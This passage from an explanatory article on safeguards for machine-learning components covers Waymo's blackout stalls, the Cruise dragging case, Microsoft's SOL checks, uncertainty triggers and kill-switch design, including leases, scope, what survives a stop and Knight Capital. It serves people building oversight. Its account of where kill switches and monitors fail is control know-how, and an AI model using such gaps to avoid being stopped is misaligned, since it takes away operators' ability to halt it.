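| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more capabilities the car has lost, the worse the place where it stops. In state 5 it may block traffic, and other drivers may run into it. Stopping there is still safer than driving without a working system.

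### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

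They also worked well for several hours in this outage. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that the trouble began at about 5 pm, when requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

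The filing lists 829 vehicles that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic jams rather than dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure looks like the number of stops, since Waymo had far fewer cars in the area.

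The cars' locations mattered more than their number. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waiting at an intersection let each car avoid the risk of a crash with cross traffic, but the delays affected people elsewhere in the city, and a safety check on a single car doesn't cover them.

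Waymo had the same capacity problem as the bank. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles as of February 2026, or one for every 43. If staffing was similar in December, simultaneous requests from 9% of the 829 cars would have occupied every assistant. That ratio works when requests are spread out, but a power cut causes many at once.

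The outage also affected other things the fallback relied on. Waymo had started returning some cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. City officials had trouble reaching the company and got through only after the mayor called personally, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact when the 5G network failed. Waymo blames the backlog in its accounts and doesn't mention a lost connection, so the network's role is unclear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis blocked others. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then achieve little, because a car at the back can't move until the one in front does.

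Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. The alert would have given it more time to act. Marking the area solves the capacity problem by relying less on the human check and more on the learned driver. That may be right, given how many signals the cars crossed, but the total of 7,000 doesn't separate crossings that a person confirmed from the rest. Outsiders also don't know how often the human check prevents a mistake. In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Senator Ed Markey says none of the seven companies he questioned disclosed how often remote assistants intervene.

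The human check can also be wrong. All seven companies claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker, but Senator Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would help, but a company is unlikely to pay for enough people to answer a whole fleet at once. Limiting the wait would also help. A car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds could leave the intersection and park. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, says Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection.

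Even a parked or waiting car can eventually become a hazard. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how some Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. A stopped car that may have to move again needs enough charge to do so, and the company should send someone before the battery runs out.

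### The Cruise car that pulled over

Pulling over would have helped at San Francisco's dark intersections, but it caused serious harm there on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked about a quarter of a second before it hit her, slowing only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise included in its filing, concluded that an attentive human driver probably couldn't have avoided the collision either.

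The robotaxi stopped less than two seconds after the impact. It stood still for under a tenth of a second, then drove forward to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise had designed two responses to a collision of this kind. In an emergency stop, the car stayed where it was, while in an outermost-lane stop, meant for less severe collisions, it moved out of active traffic. The software selected between them based partly on where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and selected the outermost-lane stop.

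The car shouldn't have moved even then, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the spot as a suitable place to stop. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback ran as designed, but it used the wrong impact location and an incorrect map.

A monitor meant for something else finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement, and one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the growing difference put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop, and it came to rest three seconds later. The monitor helped because it used wheel speeds, which didn't depend on the cameras, the laser sensors or the map.

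Pulling over needs the same perception that has just failed to track a person, while staying put needs much less information. The harms also compare differently than at a dark intersection, because after a collision with a person, a car that stays put may block a lane for several minutes and risks being hit from behind, but one that moves may drag someone. The car should stay where it is until a person has looked, unless it has good evidence that nobody is underneath. In this case a person might have seen the problem quickly, because the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera the whole time.

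## What does a complete set of safeguards look like in a working system?

*SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft framework that checks the data, model and timing of each learning program on a cloud server. It also gives each program an independent check, much like the wheel-speed monitor in the Cruise car.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, runs 77 kinds of small management programs on its servers, which Microsoft calls agents, though they are unrelated to language models. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of them could benefit from machine learning, for example to save power or spot hardware faults early. Such a model often has to learn on the server, because the patterns in a customer's workload may last only seconds or milliseconds. Engineers can test the program before release, but not what the model will learn afterwards. Safeguards that act during use therefore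 have to catch most of the problems that admission tests would catch in a fraud model.

### Two loops and their safeguards

Azure's agents run at a lower priority than customers' work, so the server may slow or pause them without warning. If a single loop collected data, trained the model and then acted, a pause during training would leave the last action in force even if it had become unsuitable. SOL therefore runs two loops in separate threads. The Model loop learns and queues its predictions. The Actuator loop takes predictions from the queue and changes the server's settings. If no prediction arrives within a set time, the Actuator takes a safe action without one. A bank's output gate could do the same by waiting 50 milliseconds for a fraud score and applying its rules if none arrives.

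Each agent's developer has to write the safeguards, and SOL runs them on a schedule. In the Model loop, data validation checks every reading, usually against a permitted range, and SOL discards those that fail. Each prediction has an expiry time. If too few valid readings arrive, SOL sends a default prediction, which comes from a simple rule where a useful one exists. Default predictions also expire because they too rely on recent readings.

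Model assessment regularly tests whether the predictions are accurate enough. While the model fails this test, SOL withholds its predictions and sends defaults instead. The model continues to learn and predict in the background, so it can recover and SOL can detect the recovery.

The Actuator loop has a performance check that measures the effect on customers or the server, not the model's internal state. If the effect is bad, SOL calls a mitigation function to undo the damage and halts the loop until the problem is gone. This check can catch faults that the others miss, but often only after they have started causing harm.

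Finally, each agent has a clean-up function, which stops it and restores the server's normal settings. Operators can call this function at any time, even if the agent has frozen or crashed, without knowing how the agent works. Calling it twice has the same effect as calling it once, so an operator who isn't sure the first call worked can repeat it.

### The overclocking agent in four kinds of trouble

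One of the three agents built with SOL controls overclocking (running a processor above its normal speed), which helps some workloads and only wastes power on others. Every second, the agent chooses between 1.5 GHz (the normal speed in the experiments), 1.9 GHz and 2.3 GHz. It learns by trial and error from the number of instructions the processor completes, and picks a speed at random 10% of the time to keep learning. A workload that alternated between computing and idling ran only 13% faster with permanent overclocking than with the agent, but used twice as much power.

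To test the effect of bad data, the researchers replaced 5% of the readings with impossible values. Performance fell by 17% without protection but didn't fall with data validation. If most readings were bad, the model couldn't predict, and the Actuator would return to normal speed after its time limit.

*A poor policy.* The researchers then broke the model so that it always chose the highest speed. Model assessment compares the reward from overclocking with the reward expected at normal speed, averaged over the last ten one-second rounds. On a disk-limited workload, the broken model increased power use by 268% without this safeguard and by 18% with it. The remaining increase probably comes from the delay before the check reacts and from the random choices, which continue. On another workload that always benefits from overclocking, the broken model performed well, so assessment had nothing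 to detect. The fault can then stay hidden until the workload changes.

To test the effect of a delayed prediction, the researchers froze the Model loop for 30 seconds just as the workload became idle. An agent that waited for the next prediction kept overclocking throughout, which raised power use by 36%. SOL's Actuator waited five seconds and then restored the normal speed, so power use rose by 3%.

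A customer's virtual machine may sit idle for half an hour at a time. The performance check calculates the share of processor cycles that do useful work, and trips if the 90th percentile over the last 100 seconds is too low. It therefore takes about 90 quiet seconds to trip the check, but only a little over ten busy ones to end the trip. This is the reverse of hysteresis, because returning to the model is easier than leaving it. That seems reasonable here because returning too early wastes only a little power, whereas a bank that brought back a faulty fraud model too early could lose a lot of money.

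### Results for all three agents

The second agent lends a customer's idle processor cores to another virtual machine and must return them before the owner needs them. Its data validation discards periods when the owner was using every core, because the agent can't tell whether the owner would have used more. A bank similarly can't tell whether a payment it declined would have turned out to be fraudulent. The third agent moves rarely used memory to slower, cheaper hardware. To assess its model, it scans a random 10% of the memory at the highest rate and uses that sample to estimate how much activity it is missing in the rest.

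| Agent | Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclocking | 5% impossible readings | Performance down 17% | No loss |
| Overclocking | Model always picks the top speed | Power up 268% | Power up 18% |
| Overclocking | 30-second delay | Power up 36% | Power up 3% |
| Core lending | Misleading data from fully busy periods | Delays up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |
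| Core lending | Model underestimates demand | Longer delays | Effect up to 4 times smaller |
| Core lending | 1-second delay | Delays up to 30% longer | Effect up to 3 times smaller |
| Memory | Workload that keeps changing | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

*For core lending, "delays" means the response time that only 1% of the owner's requests exceed. The memory target is at most 20% of accesses going to the slower hardware.*

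The memory experiment also shows why one safeguard isn't enough. With only the performance check, the agent corrected brief problems immediately but took several minutes to recover when the model was wrong for several rounds in a row. Model assessment prevented that longer failure by keeping the bad predictions from reaching the Actuator.

All these tests ran on a single server, and the researchers chose faults that matched the safeguards. The results are good evidence that each mechanism works, but they don't show how often such faults occur among millions of servers. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the safeguards trip when nothing is wrong. At the time, Azure's production agents did no learning on the server, and the paper describes no deployment to customers.

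Linux has a simpler safeguard built in. Users can load their own scheduler, the code that decides which task runs next. *Polymorph* (2026) explains that if this scheduler produces errors or leaves tasks stuck, Linux unloads it and returns to the default one. That protects against a crash or a stall, but a learned scheduler that only makes poor choices would stay in place.

### Rules that live outside the agent

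Saxena and colleagues criticise SOL for tying each safeguard to one agent. Suppose the core-lending agent and the memory agent each delay a customer by an acceptable amount, but the total delay is unacceptable. Each agent's mitigation function can reverse only its own actions, and neither agent is responsible for the total. Saxena and colleagues also object that SOL makes developers do too much work by having them write every check, and that it can't express many useful corrective actions.

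Their alternative is a short declaration, separate from the learned component, that specifies when to check, what must be true and what to do if it isn't. A check can run on a timer or whenever the system calls a particular function. The four possible actions are to report the problem, replace the component with a fallback, retrain the component, or free resources by lowering the priority of other tasks or ending them. Software would turn the declaration into a monitor inside the operating system. All monitors share one store of measurements, so a single rule can cover the combined effect of several agents.

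In the paper, Saxena and colleagues test this idea only with the LinnOS check and its 5% limit, and they show the result as a graph of one run. They don't measure the monitor's overhead or compare different limits, so the test does little more than demonstrate the mechanism.

The rule also covers only one kind of mistake. *Towards Learned Predictability of Storage Systems* (2023) explains that when LinnOS predicts a request will be slow, it withdraws the request and returns an error code so that the application can try another disk with the same data. The first disk's speed on that request is never measured, so a wrong "slow" prediction goes undetected. A model that rejected every request would therefore never break the rule. The declaration is very short, but a developer still has to write the code that measures the mistake rate and find a sensible limit for it.

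### Training wheels for a component that learns in use

SOL's overclocking agent can make random choices safely because a bad one wastes only a second of extra power. In other systems, mistakes accumulate. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, by Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, studies a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. The load balancer can also send a copy of a slow request to a second server, but too many copies overload the system, and queues can then grow faster than the servers can clear them.

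The "training wheels" let the network decide while every queue is shorter than 100 requests. Once a queue reaches that limit, a simple policy takes over and sends each request, without duplicating it, to the server with the shortest queue. It stays in control until all the queues are empty. Unlike Simplex, this design doesn't predict whether the next action will be safe. It can wait until a queue reaches the limit because 100 requests are still easy to clear, provided total load is below the servers' capacity.

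The network also has to learn to avoid the fallback. An untrained network does worse than the simple policy, so it could improve its results by filling the queues as fast as possible and letting the fallback take over. Mao and colleagues therefore added a penalty. Training minimises

Σ Δtᵢ × Mᵢ + β × Σ Δtᵢ × Fᵢ

where Δtᵢ is the length of step i, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 while the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. With β set to 500, a second on the fallback costs as much as 500 requests waiting for an extra second.

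They also prove that forbidding a set of states doesn't change the best policy if that policy never enters them. But if the best policy sometimes let a queue grow to 120, a limit of 100 would rule that policy out.

In a simulation with ten servers, Mao and colleagues changed the workload three times without warning. The queues passed 100 after each change, but the fallback kept them below 300 and the average response time below 100 milliseconds while the network adapted. Without the fallback, response times grew out of control within the first 1% of the experiment. On two of the workloads, the adapted network's response times were 9.8% and 11.5% lower than those of the best fixed rule. These are useful gains, but a simulated load balancer has an unusually good fallback. Mao and colleagues give self-driving vehicles as an example of a system without a guaranteed safe fallback.

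### What newer systems have measured

Writing a rule for every possible failure is difficult, so *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's uncertainty as the trigger instead. The paper tests this on three tasks with very different time limits.

Gohil and colleagues tested models that predict how much memory bandwidth Google's servers will need. Ordinary models were wrong by 7% to 9% on familiar types of server and by 56% to 94% on a new type. A Bayesian neural network, which predicts a range instead of a single value, was less accurate on familiar servers, but its uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 on the new type. An engineer who saw that rise could run a slow, detailed simulation instead of relying on the prediction.

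Another task was to assign processors to the parts of a web application. The learned controller was trained for up to 150 users and handled that range well, but at 450 users more than 22% of requests missed their target. Switching to a standard scaling rule when the model was uncertain reduced the number of missed targets by up to 16%, depending on the method. The rule runs alongside the model, so its answer is ready when the gate rejects the model's prediction.

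The third task used Heimdall, a newer model that predicts slow disk requests. When a request looked unlike the training data, the system sent it to two disks and used the first answer. The 99.9th-percentile delay fell by 56% or 57%, depending on how the researchers measured distance from the training data.

*Predicting, Fast and Slow* (Bogdan, 2026) disputes what that last result means. Bogdan replayed 57 recorded workloads to test whether nine uncertainty measures could identify Heimdall's wrong predictions. The measures' median scores were between 0.46 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Heimdall labelled 52% of requests slow when only 30% were, and in the median workload 73% of its mistakes were false "slow" predictions, which the LinnOS guardrail doesn't count. A measure of how unfamiliar an input is can't detect a bias that the model also shows on familiar inputs.

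A simple table of outcomes for similar recent requests scored 0.68. Most of its advantage came from learning Heimdall's bias, and it did no better than existing measures on one of two other tasks, so it isn't a general replacement. Bogdan also rebuilt the distance method on different disks and found reductions of 3% to 24% instead of 56% or 57%. He can't say whether the disks, the workloads or the training caused the difference.

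He found that when backup copies were already in use for requests that took too long, even a selector given the list of predictions that had been wrong in an earlier replay improved the worst delays by at most 13% over the better of the two practical methods. Sending almost any request to two disks helps. A good fallback can therefore make a poor trigger look effective, so engineers should measure separately whether the trigger finds the model's mistakes.

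*Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (Tsai, 2026) describes a guard that needs no trigger. It surrounds a learned component that decides which requests an AI service accepts. The guard reserves a fixed number of places for customers with guaranteed service and always serves them first. The learned component can only make proposals about the remaining places, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the model is right. In 40 runs on real hardware, none of 2,880 protected requests missed its deadline, compared with 86% to 94% without the guard.

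The guard depends on the service having enough capacity. When Tsai reserved 19% more work than the hardware could handle, 69% of protected requests were late. In a test with real, bursty traffic, about a third of protected requests didn't get timely service because demand exceeded the reserved places. The guard also relies on labels to identify protected customers, and it can't correct a false one.

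### The cost in speed and effort

A disk request takes about 100 microseconds, which limits the choice of safeguards to fast ones. Gohil and colleagues needed 7 microseconds for a distance check and 238 for their Bayesian network, so only the distance check was practical. Bogdan timed a distance check at 19 nanoseconds, which suggests that much of the 7 microseconds came from Gohil and colleagues' implementation. Monitors inside the operating system can also be fast. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) measured 149 nanoseconds per call for a security monitor built on eBPF, the Linux mechanism that Saxena and colleagues propose for their guardrails.

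A bank that scores payments in a few milliseconds could spare even the 238 microseconds. Memory and processor use might still be a problem, since the Bayesian network that Gohil and colleagues used to assign processors needed 760 MB of memory and 98% of the available processor time.

The engineering effort is harder to measure, because the number of lines of code is a poor guide to it. The original core-lending agent had about 1,900 lines, and the SOL version, with its full set of safeguards, has 1,990, an increase of only 5%. The developers also had to find a measurable sign of harm for each agent, such as the time a customer's tasks wait for a processor, and they chose most of the settings by experiment. Someone has to repeat that work when the hardware or the workload changes.

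Published results rarely include everything a buyer needs to judge this drawback. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting how often a safeguard intervenes and how often the system uses its fallback, along with the results, the violations and the overhead of prediction and monitoring. It also warns that adding a fallback doesn't by itself provide a proven guarantee. The example bank could start with a trial without injected faults, which would show how many of its 1,000,000 daily payments the safeguards send to the weaker fallback when the model is working normally.

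## How does a kill switch work, and what must it reach?

SOL's clean-up function stops one program on one server. Suppose the example bank runs its fraud model on 20 servers, each handling 50,000 payments a day. To stop the model, an operator has to turn it off on all 20, make sure it stays off if a server restarts, and then deal with the decisions it has already made. Futures exchanges have the same problem when a trading firm's software goes wrong, and some publish how their kill switches work.

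### From the command to the last server

Someone must first have the authority to use the kill switch. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* lists administrators at the trading firm, at the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, and at the exchange as able to stop the trading firm's orders. A bank might authorise any fraud analyst or engineer on duty to act alone. If the bank buys its model from a supplier, the contract should specify who may stop it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes this as an open question for AI inside business software.

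The system then has to check who sent the command. Cboe's futures exchange requires an API key, a secret code that identifies the user's software, and a separate kill-switch privilege granted by an administrator at the user's firm, according to FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API*. These checks have to work while other systems are down. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* notes that a bad change at Meta can also affect the internal tools that engineers need to undo it. Similarly, if a bank's operators sign in through the servers that run its fraud model, a failure of those servers could lock them out.

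Stopping should be easier than restarting. A firm can stop itself through Cboe's website, but only the exchange's trade desk can reset the switch, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*. Cboe also lifts the stop automatically when its system restarts for the next trading segment. A bank should avoid automatic resets, because a faulty model would return without anyone deciding to restart it. At CME Group, a trading firm can't lift a stop imposed by its clearing firm, but one administrator at a trading firm can lift a colleague's stop, which is risky if the two disagree about what is happening.

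The command must then reach every server. In the simplest design, the operator changes a central setting and software copies it to each one. At Facebook this usually took well under 30 seconds, according to a talk description from PyCon (2016), and @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports that changes now reach more than a million servers in seconds. The example bank receives about 350 payments in 30 seconds. Each change should also carry a higher number than the last, so that a server can ignore older changes that arrive late. Otherwise a delayed "on" command from the morning could override an "off" command sent that afternoon.

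When the command arrives, the server's output gate should switch to the fallback from the very next payment, so it has to read the setting just before each decision. If it reads the setting only at the start of a batch of 500 payments, and the command arrives partway through, the model will still decide the rest of the batch. After a restart, the server should use the fallback until it has read the current setting. The model can usually keep running in shadow mode, unless it is using memory that the fallback needs.

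Finally, the operator has to check whether the stop worked, because sending the command doesn't guarantee that every server received it. Each server should report its state, and the operator should compare these reports with a separately maintained list of servers, since a server that someone forgot to include won't report anything. The bank should also count the payments that the model is still deciding, which should be zero. If one of the 20 servers missed the command, the count would rise by about 35 payments a minute, which is easy to see.

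All of this takes much longer if the switch isn't ready. In June 2025, faulty data crashed a Google Cloud service that checks customers' usage limits. The data spread worldwide within seconds, according to Google's report, which the software company Ventrata reproduced on its status page. Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, but their "red button" for disabling the faulty part was only ready about 25 minutes into the incident and finished rolling out at minute 40. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* quotes Google's admission that the new code had no feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn it off. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, still considers the response quite fast. The example bank would handle about 28,000 payments in 40 minutes.

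### When the network fails

Suppose a network fault cuts off one of the 20 servers just before the operator presses the switch, so the "off" flag never reaches that server. Facebook's servers keep using their last local copy of the settings in this situation, which is a sensible way to keep a website running. With a kill switch, though, it means the cut-off server keeps using the faulty model.

The alternative is a permission, often called a lease, that expires unless the server renews it. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and each server asks a central service to renew it every 10 seconds. To stop the model, the operator tells the service to refuse all renewals. Connected servers get the refusal within about 10 seconds. A disconnected server can't renew, so its gate disables the model within 60 seconds without receiving any command.

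The drawback is that a long outage of the central service disables a healthy model. If the service is down for an hour, all 20 servers stop using the model and send about 41,000 payments to the weaker fallback. An outage of 30 seconds does no harm, because every server has at least about 50 seconds left on its permission.

| Situation | Pushed "off" flag | Permission that expires after 60 seconds |
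|---|---|---|
| Operator stops the model, network works | Model out within seconds | Model out within about 10 seconds |
| Operator stops the model, one server is cut off | That server keeps using the model | That server drops the model within 60 seconds |
| Central service fails for an hour | Model continues, and nobody can stop it centrally | Model out everywhere after about a minute |
| Attacker blocks the messages | Attacker can keep a faulty model running | Attacker can remove a healthy model |

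Exchanges offer trading firms a version of the expiring permission. The "cancel on disconnect" option in CME Group's *Risk Management Services* cancels a firm's waiting orders if its connection breaks unexpectedly. For a similar reason, a security specialist quoted by IT Brew recommends time-limited credentials for AI agents.

The server should time the 60-second permission with a clock that nobody can set back. Even with such a clock, the server could still check the permission, freeze for five minutes, and then decline a payment after the permission has expired. The next system in line can prevent this by rejecting any decision that arrives with an expired permission.

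For the example bank, I would combine the two: a pushed flag for speed and a permission lasting perhaps 15 minutes for servers that the flag doesn't reach. Most network faults would then end before the permission expired and the model turned off. A shorter permission makes sense where the fallback is nearly as good as the model, or where a few minutes of bad decisions could be disastrous.

### How much to stop

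CME Group's kill switch can stop trading at three levels: one trading connection, one trading firm, or everything that a clearing firm guarantees. Stopping a higher level also stops everything below it. A bank could similarly stop one version of its fraud model, the model's decisions for one group of customers, or all automatic fraud decisions. It could also stop only the model's automatic declines and keep showing the model's scores to reviewers.

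A narrow stop disrupts less but requires some idea of the cause. If all the complaints come from a country with 5% of the traffic, a stop for that country affects 50,000 payments a day instead of 1,000,000. When nobody knows the cause, it is safer to stop the whole model first and then bring parts back.

A kill switch may also cover less or more than the operator expects. A trading firm may use one clearing firm for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and another for the Chicago Board of Trade. If the first clearing firm presses the switch, the trading firm can still trade on the second exchange. A bank's switch might similarly stop card payments but miss transfers scored by the same model. A broad switch can disable too much, such as fallback rules that run in the same program as the model.

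### What remains after the stop

Stopping a program doesn't stop everything it has started. CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)* warns that when the exchange closes a firm's connection, the firm's existing orders stay live unless the firm uses cancel on disconnect. CME Group's *Kill Switch* explains that the switch blocks new orders in less than a second but may take longer to cancel existing ones. The switch leaves mass quotes (prices that a firm submits in bulk) in place, and it doesn't cancel waiting orders while the market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens.

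The bank's fraud model can leave several things behind:

| What remains | Example | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached scores | A customer retries a payment, and the server reuses the score from ten minutes ago | Label scores with the model version, and have the gate reject those from a stopped version |
| Queued declines | 4,000 transfers are waiting in a queue, already marked for decline | Add a second gate at the end of the queue |
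| Copies in other services | The lending department uses the same score to set credit limits | List every user of the score, and connect each one to the switch |
| In-flight actions | The bank has approved the €180 headphones, but the shop hasn't sent them yet | Find the affected payments and decide which to reverse |
| Lasting effects | The model blocked hundreds of cards this morning | Check the cards again before unblocking them |

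Reversing all of a faulty model's decisions could be as harmful as leaving them in place. Suppose the model blocked 3,000 cards in an hour, including 8 that thieves were using. Unblocking them all would let the thieves use those 8 again. The bank could instead text the cardholders to ask whether they recognise their recent purchases, and unblock each card once its owner confirms them. To find the affected cards, the bank needs a record of which model version made each decision. Without that record, it would have to go through all 41,700 payments from the hour.

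### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of about 45 minutes of unintended trading by its order router, a program called SMARS. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out what went wrong. (Knight settled with the SEC, the US securities regulator, without admitting or denying its findings.)

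SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading system and sent one or more "child" orders to the market to fill each one. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when a parent order was complete.

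In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight SMARS servers in stages. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. From 212 parent orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and about $3.15 billion of short positions, meaning stock it had sold without owning.

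Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

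Knight's engineers looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But they left the flag on incoming orders, so it now activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem much worse.

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped new orders without anyone having to find the cause or the faulty server. It wouldn't have undone earlier trades, but if losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

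SMARS was hand-written software with no learned component, but the case still applies because a kill switch acts from outside a component and doesn't depend on how that component makes decisions. If anything, the argument for stopping first and diagnosing later is stronger for a learned component, which may have no faulty line of code to find.

### A hospital turns off its sepsis alerts

People at the University of Michigan's hospital had weeks to decide, and they did so without an automatic trigger. The hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*), and the hospital issued an alert at a score of 6.

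In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, its clinical AI committee turned off the sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting far too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to the pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

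It is less certain whether the alerts were wrong. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. But the study didn't measure the model's accuracy, and the remaining patients were probably sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The pause seems reasonable either way, since even correct alerts are of little use to nurses who can't respond to them.

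Monitoring the daily alert rate might have prompted the question sooner. In the eight weeks before the first cases, 9% to 10% of patients triggered an alert each day. The share rose to 11% one week after the week of the first case, and to 15% the week after that. These figures cover all 24 hospitals, so Michigan's own may have differed.

The hospital could also stop the model without losing much, because the fallback was the doctors and nurses who were already treating every patient. In earlier data from the same hospital, the model had missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a later study of the model's second version, still found a high alert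 burden and suggested ways to silence some alerts, which would be a narrower stop than turning off the whole model.

### When is it worth pressing the switch?

Stopping a component causes more problems when people rely on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the sudden loss of an AI model could disrupt work overnight. This gives operators a reason to delay a shutdown, and they may delay it too long.

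Suppose the example bank's fraud model normally misses 49 frauds a day, while its fallback rules miss 120. At 100 units per fraud, a needless stop costs 7,100 units a day. If the model is broken and misses all 200 frauds, switching to the rules saves 8,000. If q is the probability that the model is broken, the bank should stop it when

q × 8,000 > (1 − q) × 7,100, which means q > 0.47.

For this fault, the bank should be nearly 50% sure before it presses the switch. If the suspected fault is instead that the model declines 20% of honest customers rather than the usual 1%, the extra declines cost about 3.8 million units a day, at 20 units each. Provided the rules decline no more honest customers than a working model does, the bank should then stop the model when q is above 0.2%, so a few credible complaints would be enough reason to stop it.

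The person on duty may hesitate to press the switch, because people are much more likely to notice a needless stop than a justified one that came 20 minutes late. The bank can help by agreeing in advance on conditions for pressing it, such as forty complaints in ten minutes, and by not blaming anyone who follows them. Narrower switches also help, because people will press a switch sooner if it disrupts less.

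Attackers can also exploit a kill switch. Fraudsters who know the fallback rules would benefit from the model being stopped, and a dishonest employee could press the switch just before a planned fraud. Requiring two people to press it would make this harder but would slow the response to a real emergency. It seems better to let one person stop the model, alert the others immediately and require two people to restart it. Pressing the switch can also cause an outage, as it did at Cloudflare in December 2025.

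Even so, having no working switch is probably the more common problem. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported by ITPro, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so the figure may be too high.

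## How are language models and AI agents gated and stopped?

Suppose the example bank also uses a language-model agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries it out. The model's requests to that software are called tool calls. The agent handles 1,000 disputed payments a day. For each one, it reads the customer's message, looks up the account, and then refunds the payment, blocks the card or writes a reply. The bank needs gates on the text that goes into the model, the text that comes out and each tool call, because it can't check the agent with a range and a threshold as it does a fraud score.

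### Classifiers and fallback models

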